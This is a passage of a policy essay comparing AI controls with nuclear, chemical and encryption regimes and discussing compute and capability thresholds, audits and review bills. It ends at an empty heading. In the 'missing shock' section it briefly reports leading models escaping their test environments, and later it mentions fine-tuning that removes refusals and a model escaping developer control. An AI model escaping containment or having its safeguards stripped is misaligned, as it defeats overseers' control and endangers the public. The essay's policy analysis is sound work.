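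Sorting users by type is also becoming harder. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyber operation, so a provider that sees an advanced attack cannot assume a state is responsible. Qi Haotian, a contributor to the Brookings essays, adds that models, data, skilled people and cloud services move between the state and private sectors, so dividing actors neatly into state and non-state is misleading.

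Uncertainty about who is asking matters more for some capabilities than others. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so a provider can refuse nearly everyone and make exceptions for researchers it has checked. Automated AI research is useful mainly to organisations with large numbers of chips, and these organisations are easier to identify than individual users. Cyber operations are the most difficult case because defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. Refusing everyone would leave defenders worse off, so the provider has to judge who is asking, often from little more than an account and a payment method.

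## Working out which nuclear and chemical controls carry over

IAEA accounting suits nuclear weapons because of the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. Before applying the same kind of control to AI, a government should check whether any part of AI has similar properties. The answer differs for chips, weights and hosted models.

### What makes a good easy to control

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states have agreed to limit some technologies and not others, even though almost all have both military and civilian uses. They point to how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. If the technology is everywhere, close inspection also exposes secrets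 unrelated to the agreement, so states refuse it. Agreement is hardest where both problems occur, as they do with AI.

Their theory concerns agreements between states, but a government or company trying to deny a good to an actor of concern has more to consider. If production depends on a scarce input that officials can count, they can withhold it, and the finished product may become excludable, meaning that its holder can in practice keep others from it. Visible production helps outsiders discover a secret programme, and denial lasts longer when a good is hard to copy. Ownership matters because officials can give orders to a state laboratory but have to write rules for a private firm. Officials know what they have to prevent when a good becomes valuable only above some minimum amount, but they have no obvious place to draw a line when its value grows gradually. Restrictions also do more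 harm when much of the economy depends on the good.

The table rates five items on these properties. A rating of "good" means that the property makes the item easier to control. Fissile material here means the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The ratings are judgements, and several of the mixed ones are debatable.

| Property | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | AI chips | Model weights | Hosted models |
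|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce and countable | Good: few producers, measured in kilograms | Mixed: measurable, but industry makes many in bulk | Good: few firms make the best ones, and each is a separate object | Poor: one file yields any number of copies | Mixed: a provider can count accounts, but one person can open several |
| Visible production | Mixed: large plants, though some states hid theirs | Poor: a weapons plant can look like a pesticide plant | Good: a handful of advanced factories | Mixed: outsiders can see a large data centre but not the work inside | Poor: only the provider sees the requests |
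| Military use distinct from civilian use | Good: instruments can measure enrichment | Mixed: clear for some ingredients of nerve agents, unclear for bulk chemicals | Poor: the same chip serves both | Poor: the same file serves both | Mixed: the provider can read requests, but users can disguise them |
| Hard to copy | Good: a producer has to make every kilogram afresh | Mixed: many chemists know the methods, but production takes a plant | Good: competitors need years to catch up | Poor: copying a file is quick and cheap | Mixed: users cannot copy the model but can distil it |
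| State ownership or close state control | Good: states own it or license it strictly | Mixed: private, but firms must declare what they handle | Mixed: private, with export licences | Poor: private, and in anyone's hands after publication | Mixed: private, but few firms run the leading models |
| Value at a clear threshold | Good: a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium | Mixed: a terrorist attack takes little, a battlefield takes tonnes | Poor: each extra chip helps a little | Poor: a slightly older model is still useful | Poor: same as for weights |
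| Small role in the economy | Good: few civilian users need weapons-grade material | Poor: makers of plastics, medicines and pesticides need them | Poor: most AI services need them | Poor: the same model serves many industries | Poor: many businesses rely on them |

Fissile material does well on nearly every row of the table, but even its military and civilian uses are not fully separate. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent, so an inspector can tell the materials apart, but the same centrifuges can produce either.

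Chips are easy to control as physical objects because few companies can make the best ones and each chip has a physical location, but their use is hard to control because the same chip can run software for a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Model weights are hard to control in almost every respect. Hosted models are more like a laboratory that makes DNA to order than like any material, because the provider can check each customer and refuse dangerous requests, just as the laboratory can refuse an order for a dangerous sequence.

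### How well the older controls worked

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared in 1963. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits "a robust nonproliferation regime" with this. A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay gives the regime much less credit. The news site Minval translated it into Russian, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* retells it in Romanian.

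According to the essay, superpower pressure and high costs often did more than international institutions to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes because the United States offered protection and market access and threatened to withdraw military support. Libya gave in to prolonged pressure from the United States and Britain. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled its devices as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which were determined and could withstand pressure, all built the bomb. China and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, joined it only in 1992.

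This is a useful correction, but the causes are harder to separate than the essay suggests. Export controls and inspections helped make a bomb expensive. South Korea was also trying to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France, which gave Washington time to notice and an obvious sale to block. The essay's claim that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme is too strong. Israel bombed a reactor in 1981, and Iraq then built up the hidden programme that inspectors found in the 1990s.

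Governments in these cases had years to change their minds or come under pressure. The nuclear record is therefore most relevant to states that train their own AI models, and much less so to actors who obtain finished ones.

The chemical record is also mixed. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. The worst failures involved a non-state group and a state whose declaration was incomplete.

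Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital. The cult had also killed people with sarin in Matsumoto the year before. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the attack is not evidence that it failed. Japan did belong to the Australia Group, but membership made little difference because the cult bought chemicals inside Japan through its own companies, and export licences do not apply to domestic sales. Aum's main difficulty was production. It had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built factory, but its sarin was impure and it never reached the output it wanted. An AI model might have helped with production, although the 2026 laboratory trial with novices gives little reason to assume that the help would have been decisive.

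Syria joined the convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and joint UN-OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. Syrian forces also used chlorine, which is not on any of the convention's schedules. Members of the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

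Inspectors verified that the chemicals Syria declared were destroyed, but they could not prove that the declaration was complete. This problem would be worse with AI. Workers can weigh 1,300 tonnes of chemicals as they destroy them. An inspector can watch a company or government erase a model file but has no comparable way to show that no other copy exists.

### The chemical industry as a precedent

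Despite its failures, the chemical regime may be a better guide to AI than the nuclear one. It covers a large private industry with thousands of mostly legitimate plants, and it bans chemicals for certain purposes rather than outright.

A government could structure its AI rules like the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could forbid anyone to use any AI model to help with a chemical or biological weapon, and keep a separate list of tested capabilities that require a developer to report or accept an inspection. Using a model for such a weapon would be illegal even if the capability involved was not on the list. The convention also lets a plant's operators cover equipment irrelevant to an inspection, and AI companies would want similar protection for their trade secrets.

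The schedules also show how slowly such lists can change. Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichok during the Cold War. The convention's general ban covered them from the start, but members put them on Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attacker used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. A similar list for AI would probably need to change faster, because developers release new models every few months.

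A chemical company can give up sarin without losing any business, and many companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, but an AI developer's most profitable product is often the model that worries officials. Chemical inspectors can also learn a good deal from quantities, since a small laboratory has no obvious need for 100 tonnes of a precursor, but a harmful answer from an AI model may be no longer than a harmless one.

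By 1990 Washington and Moscow no longer considered chemical weapons essential and had agreed to destroy most of theirs, whereas the American and Chinese governments both want more AI for their armed forces. The chemical precedent therefore looks more useful for regulating companies within a country than for a treaty between rivals. This fits the argument in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast by LaRoche and Panda (2026), that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

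### Earlier attempts to control software

Uranium and chemicals say little about how to control something that people can copy for almost nothing. Governments have tried this with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. During the Cold War, the United States treated encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s exporters could generally sell only products with weak keys of about 40 bits. The strength of a key depends on how many possibilities an attacker has to try:

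number of possible keys = 2^(length of the key in bits)

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on ordinary workstations.

Strong encryption was already spreading abroad by then. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal investigators spent three years on his case and dropped it in 1996 without charging him. The export rules allowed printed books, so supporters published PGP's code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers outside the United States scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

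Export controls on encryption mostly affected law-abiding American companies, which sold weaker products to foreign customers, while anyone determined to hide messages could download PGP. Some of the damage long outlasted the rules. In 2015, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

Open-weight models resemble the encryption program PGP in that a developer cannot recall copies after release. However, a skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics on a home computer, and nobody can train a leading AI model that way. The encryption episode is therefore good evidence against trying to control copies of a model after release, but much weaker evidence against controlling chips or restricting access to hosted models.

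A later case involved a tool closer to today's worries about AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 countries that agree on common export controls for conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 it added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine runs. Members wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

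When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the Wassenaar control in May 2015, security specialists objected that they too used the listed technology. A researcher who found a flaw in foreign software might have needed an export licence to explain it to the company that could repair it. Firms that test their customers' defences might have needed licences too. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 Wassenaar members added exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision.

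The European experience exposed a different weakness. The rule let Italian officials refuse export licences, but they still had to use that power. In 2015 they gave a broad licence to Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold surveillance software to governments, and they revoked it the following year. Between those two decisions, an intruder published the company's internal files and source code, which put the code within reach of people who would never have applied for a licence.

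Cyber-capable AI models are dual-use in the same way, and a rule that defines them by what they can do will probably restrict defenders first. The 2017 exceptions offer a partial solution because they depend on what someone is sharing and why. A hosted provider could apply a similar test to each request, but an export official couldn't when deciding whether a whole file may leave the country.

### The programme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

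The fullest attempt to carry weapons controls over to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They want states to deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. They also propose a three-part nonproliferation policy aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states.

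**Compute security** means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. The aim is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips are still there, and would confirm that old ones have been scrapped. The chips could also transmit their location, or stop working unless regularly authorised.

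**Information security** protects model weights and research ideas, as governments protect weapon designs. Companies would limit access to the people who need it and vet their staff more thoroughly, with help from intelligence agencies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want protection good enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Trying to keep those states out could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

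**AI security** means preventing misuse of the models that the public can use. Developers would strengthen their model safeguards and check the identity of scientists who need sensitive help. Governments would test these protections. The proposal favours legal liability over licences for developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

The case for the first part rests heavily on the claim that computing power determines capability. The authors report a correlation of 96.5 percent between the two, for models trained with roughly 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP. This is good evidence that more computing produces better models, but it does not mean that a particular ability will always need the same amount. Developers keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose that the computing needed for some dangerous ability halves every eight months:

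computing needed after t months = computing needed today ÷ 2^(t ÷ 8)

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ after two years, an eighth as much. The eight-month figure is only an illustration, but the compute needed is clearly falling, so rules based on chips need regular revision. Weapon designers can also use less plutonium, but physics limits how much less, so a rule based on kilograms can last for decades.

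Compute security is also poorly suited to its intended targets, since a terrorist cell can use someone else's model and is more likely to encounter the other two parts of the programme. It would probably do more to slow a major power, but the proposed strategy relies mainly on deterrence for major powers.

The information security part is modest by comparison and seems more realistic. Even the Manhattan Project failed to keep out Soviet spies. According to Hatz's 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that key ideas would leak from an AI project with similar security. But a company that cannot stop Chinese intelligence might still stop a criminal gang, and that would be useful even without perfect secrecy.

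### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Business leaders and officials were comparing AI with nuclear weapons well before the CIA director did so in 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Elon Musk called AI the greater risk, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. Some critics of the comparison doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe on a nuclear scale. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, mentions experts who think the parallel distracts from more realistic dangers, such as an AI failure in national infrastructure. But criminals and state hackers are already using AI, so the case for denying it to hostile actors does not depend on a risk of extinction.

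AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) accepts that AI matters to national security but objects to governing it through nuclear-style nonproliferation. It argues that AI is general-purpose, that it has no input that can be withheld from others, and that its value grows by degrees.

#### Generality

Nuclear power provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. AI Frontiers adds that AI is only one of many things that could help a country build weapons of mass destruction. Having more physicists with doctorates would also help, but "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

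Governments have controlled the spread of knowledge, but only in some subjects and for some students. In 2006 the UN Security Council told states to prevent specialised training of Iranians in subjects that could contribute to sensitive nuclear work, and Britain vets many foreign postgraduates in certain technical fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention is similarly selective in how it regulates the chemical industry, which serves many purposes.

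AI capabilities are harder to restrict selectively than university teaching. A university can refuse a student a place on one course, but a single set of model weights contains capabilities in many subjects. Restricting a whole model therefore also blocks its other uses, nearly all of them harmless, which is a strong objection to doing so. The objection is weak when a hosted model refuses only particular requests, because its other uses remain available.

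#### Excludability

AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel" whose members can withhold something others cannot get elsewhere, and argues that AI has no equivalent. Nvidia dominates the design of the best chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them with machines from the Dutch company ASML, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of chips to China. Chinese firms may eventually match these companies, and better algorithms can reduce the need for chips.

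The nuclear bottleneck was largely industrial, as it is for chips. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriched uranium and plutonium have to be manufactured, so suppliers could withhold the skill and equipment needed to make them. Nuclear controls also leaked, most famously through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so some smuggling doesn't prove that a control is worthless.

Supporters of chip controls accept some of the differences. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, for example, consider chips harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive. Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments prepared the technical methods in advance. Those methods do not yet exist at scale.

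The strongest part of the objection is that the lead from export controls is temporary. AI Frontiers accepts that controls can give a country a lead, but expects competitors to catch up and asks what the country will do before then. Nuclear suppliers have kept part of their lead for half a century. The lead from chip controls will be shorter unless chips remain as hard to make and as necessary as they are now.

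#### Value by degrees

Even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, so governments have a clear event to prevent. AI Frontiers argues that AI is more like the combustion engine, because how well it performs matters more than whether a country has it. It says superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, might be an exception, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

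One bomb may give a state most of what it wants, so a nuclear control that fails once has largely failed. The advantage from AI is more likely to grow steadily as models improve, so keeping a rival a year behind is useful even if the rival already has AI. Partial and temporary controls therefore make more sense for AI than for bombs. But setting a threshold for control is harder for AI, because a model just below it is almost as dangerous as one just above it.

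Some abilities may still arrive fairly suddenly. A model that can complete nine of the ten steps of a cyberattack may be of little use to an amateur who cannot do the tenth, while a slightly better model could complete all ten. That improvement would matter more to an amateur than to a state with its own hackers.

AI Frontiers favors building on existing bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, along with common standards. These are sensible models for making AI safe for people who want to use it properly, but they offer much less protection against an actor of concern, who has no reason to seek approval.

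#### Private control and the missing shock

The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval translated makes some of the same points and adds two. Private companies with strong commercial incentives are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it, whereas states built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly. AI has also had no event like the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to turn fear into political action. According to the essay, recent incidents in which leading models escaped their test environments are unlikely to create lasting pressure, because they have not caused large-scale harm and are remote from most people's lives.

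The first point is a good reason to look beyond the nuclear regime, but the chemical convention shows that states can agree on rules for private firms. Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt the second. In 1946, when memories of Hiroshima were fresh, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The NPT opened for signature 22 years later. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the difference to the superpowers' interests. In their account, Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance, while the NPT became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. A disaster might make AI controls more popular, but rivals would still need to believe that the controls served their interests.

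#### What researchers use the analogy for

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and concluded that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. The review found that many of the works do not depend on the technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, while others use the history as a warning, or to show that governments have seriously considered ideas as radical as international ownership. Many of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also explain why a copy of the agency would fail, for example because software changes quickly and is hard to monitor.

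That conclusion is reasonable but limited. The review excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely enough with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so its sample leans towards researchers who already found nuclear history worth studying. The review also describes how researchers use the comparison but does not show that the resulting policies would work.

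Both sides largely agree about published weights. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. Sastry and colleagues, who favour chip controls, concede that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine their approach. Any control on weights therefore has to come before release, so someone has to decide in advance how capable a model can be and still be published.

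## Setting the threshold above which controls apply

A useful threshold separates dangerous cases from ordinary ones in a way that outsiders can check, and it continues to do so for as long as the rule is in force. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have thresholds that do this reasonably well, and most of them are amounts of material, measured by weight.

### Kilograms and tonnes

The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which comes to about 28 kilograms of metal at 90 percent enrichment. The figures allow for manufacturing losses, which is partly why the plutonium figure is higher than the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, about 6 kilograms.

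The agency uses the 8-kilogram figure to plan inspections that would detect the loss of one significant quantity in time, which for separated plutonium means within about a month. Diverting a smaller amount is still prohibited. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the figure should be lower because a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kilograms, but the agency kept it. Whichever side was right, physics sets the minimum, so it has not changed since the 1970s.

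The Chemical Weapons Convention has several thresholds because industry uses some of the chemicals it covers far more widely than others. The table shows the main yearly thresholds.

| Schedule | Example | A plant must declare its work above | Routine inspections begin above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for research or medicine | Any declared facility |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne for most (100 kilograms or 1 kilogram for the three most toxic) | 10 tonnes for most |
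| 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The drafters could set the Schedule 3 thresholds high because the convention's general ban covers any smaller amount that someone keeps as a weapon.

### Counting computing power

AI rules have mostly set thresholds based on either the computing used to train a model or the abilities that testers find in it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in Executive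 Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month, used the same figure for exports of model weights.

The great advantage of such a line is that a developer can tell whether it will cross it before training begins:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

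A training run on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector could compare the developer's figure with its chip purchases and electricity bills. A compute threshold can also apply before anyone discovers a dangerous ability, which is useful when a model's abilities surprise even its developer.

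A threshold set in computing power weakens over time because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that it halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and other colleagues, put models from many different tests on one scale and found a faster rate, though one broadly consistent with earlier work. The table applies a slower and a faster rate to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

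| Years from now | At 3 times less a year | At 6 times less a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A developer could produce this ability while staying below the European threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster rate. Both rates describe general performance, and the rate for one dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, could be quite different. Distillation can also shorten the time.

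Developers are spending more on training, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models while missing dangerous ones trained efficiently enough to stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but also more of the dangerous ones.

A threshold set in dollars has the same problem, and the amount of compute it corresponds to also rises as chip rental prices fall. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the chips in the example above rent for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rental price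 halves, the threshold doubles to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just as dangerous abilities are becoming cheaper to produce.

The revenue test has a larger gap, because a developer that gives its weights away may never earn $500 million from them. Anthropic's proposed federal rules partly close this gap by also counting research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that they would apply to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. A small company that distils or retrains somebody else's model would still escape both bills.

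### Measuring what a model can do

Many developers use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper defines capability thresholds as levels at which specific abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the largest developers track three main areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

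OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm easier, for example by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it opens a new route, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires protections before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

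In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 under its High level for biological and chemical risks, with refusal training, live monitoring and action against accounts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In February 2026, it treated a release as High for cyber risk for the first time, as a precaution, according to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. By September, it had classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cyber risk, in the post *Path to Astra*. A government that took two years after the February decision to agree on a cyber threshold would still have been negotiating when OpenAI's models reached the next level.

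Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers serious help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. In May 2025, under an earlier naming scheme, the company activated stronger protections against the first kind of risk for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule that risk out. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it concluded that Mythos 5 without its model safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed CB-2. Because CB-2 concerns new weapons and a skilled group can gain a great deal from help with a known one, a reader who knows only that Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 would underestimate what it can do.

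Capability thresholds target dangerous abilities directly, so they can cover a small distilled model and exempt a large harmless one. But testers can measure an ability only after a developer has at least partly trained the model, and an unskilled tester may get a low score from a dangerous model. Training compute is easier to measure and can be estimated before training starts. A sensible rule would use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which controls apply. It would also require tests of smaller models when there is another reason for concern.

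The controls that apply above a threshold matter as much as where the threshold is set. *MAIAM* points out that company policies and computing thresholds mostly tell developers what to do and barely address who may obtain the capability. That is a serious gap for counterproliferation, which is mainly about who gets access. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind's framework refers to general security levels but does not specify the measures needed to reach each one, because the company expects those measures to change. This flexibility is reasonable, since attackers' methods change too, but it means outsiders cannot tell from the framework exactly how the company protects its weights.

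### Tests that stop working

A benchmark, or standard test, saturates when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Their scores then no longer show whether one model is more dangerous than another. On a 200-question test, the gap between 97 and 99 percent is four questions, which could easily be luck. A saturated test is still useful for clearing weak models, because a model that fails easy questions is unlikely to answer hard ones.

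Outsiders can spot the problem when successive models score near the maximum, or when a developer stops reporting that a model is below a level and instead says that it "cannot rule out" a higher one. OpenAI used those words about Astra and the Critical level in August 2026, a few weeks before it confirmed the classification. Experiments with people give better evidence but take longer. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results appeared in 2026.

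A model that tests below the threshold can gain abilities later, because users can train it further, connect it to hacking tools, or organise several copies to work together. The operation that Anthropic called GTG-1002 relied heavily on this kind of setup, built around a commercially available model. Signs that a model has gained abilities include a higher score when it is retested, or a report of misuse when its developer had considered it safe. Fuel for a power station can also be enriched further into bomb material, but that takes centrifuges, whereas retraining an open-weight model may take a few rented chips.

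Rules based on computing power are poor at catching these changes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small amount of training that removes a model's refusals falls far below that threshold. A 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner's office instead covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

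The words "could be modified" extend the definition to models that become dangerous only after users change them, but they are hard to apply. Testers would have to guess what users might add, and almost any capable model could become dangerous with enough extra training. The definition would be easier to enforce if it set a budget for modifications, such as what a skilled team could add for $1 million. Testers could then modify the model within that budget and report the result.

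### Who draws the line and who can see it

Developers set their own danger levels, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry survey, describes thresholds as a way to keep risks "within acceptable levels". A company has an incentive to accept more risk when its own model is close to a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

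A company does sometimes restrain itself to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is evidence that self-imposed rules can have some effect, but it doesn't show whether another examiner would have stopped the model sooner, or stopped an earlier one.

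Self-serving thresholds become visible when a company rewrites its policy as a new model approaches its threshold, or when two companies classify similar abilities differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found that developers' thresholds differ substantially in scope, specificity, and the risks they cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the US Senate in September to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits.

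Outside auditors only partly solve the problem if the company chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. In response, a panel advising California's governor suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants the state to license auditors and set the standards.

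A government agency that reviews models before release needs enough staff to finish its reviews on time. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a similar deadline in another proposal because it makes the requirement binding only to the extent that the examiner has the capacity to do the work. Without a deadline, however, an understaffed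 agency could delay a harmless model indefinitely.

Government thresholds can also be secret. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the voluntary reviews, relies on a classified benchmark. The White House also talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating cyber risks but does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*. Its columnist, Reed, thinks the secrecy matters less than critics fear because the government has hardly any established method to hide. He also thinks it is reasonable for officials to keep what they learn about offensive cyber abilities private.

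There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since they could help attackers and let developers train a model to pass. This is a weaker reason to hide the threshold. The IAEA publishes its figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium while weapon designs stay secret, and an AI agency could publish what a model must be unable to do, how many attempts it gets in testing and what tools it has. If the threshold is secret, outsiders notice an error only when the government restricts a model that seems ordinary or lets through one that later causes harm. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public and technically grounded framework, so that companies and customers would know the rules.

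Some lawmakers and companies would set the threshold by the harm a model could cause. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the government could ask a federal judge to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The list does not include chemical weapons. A harm threshold lasts longer than a computing threshold because 50 deaths will be as serious in ten years as they are now. But someone still has to test the model beforehand to estimate whether it could contribute to such harm.

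### A hazard scale for AI

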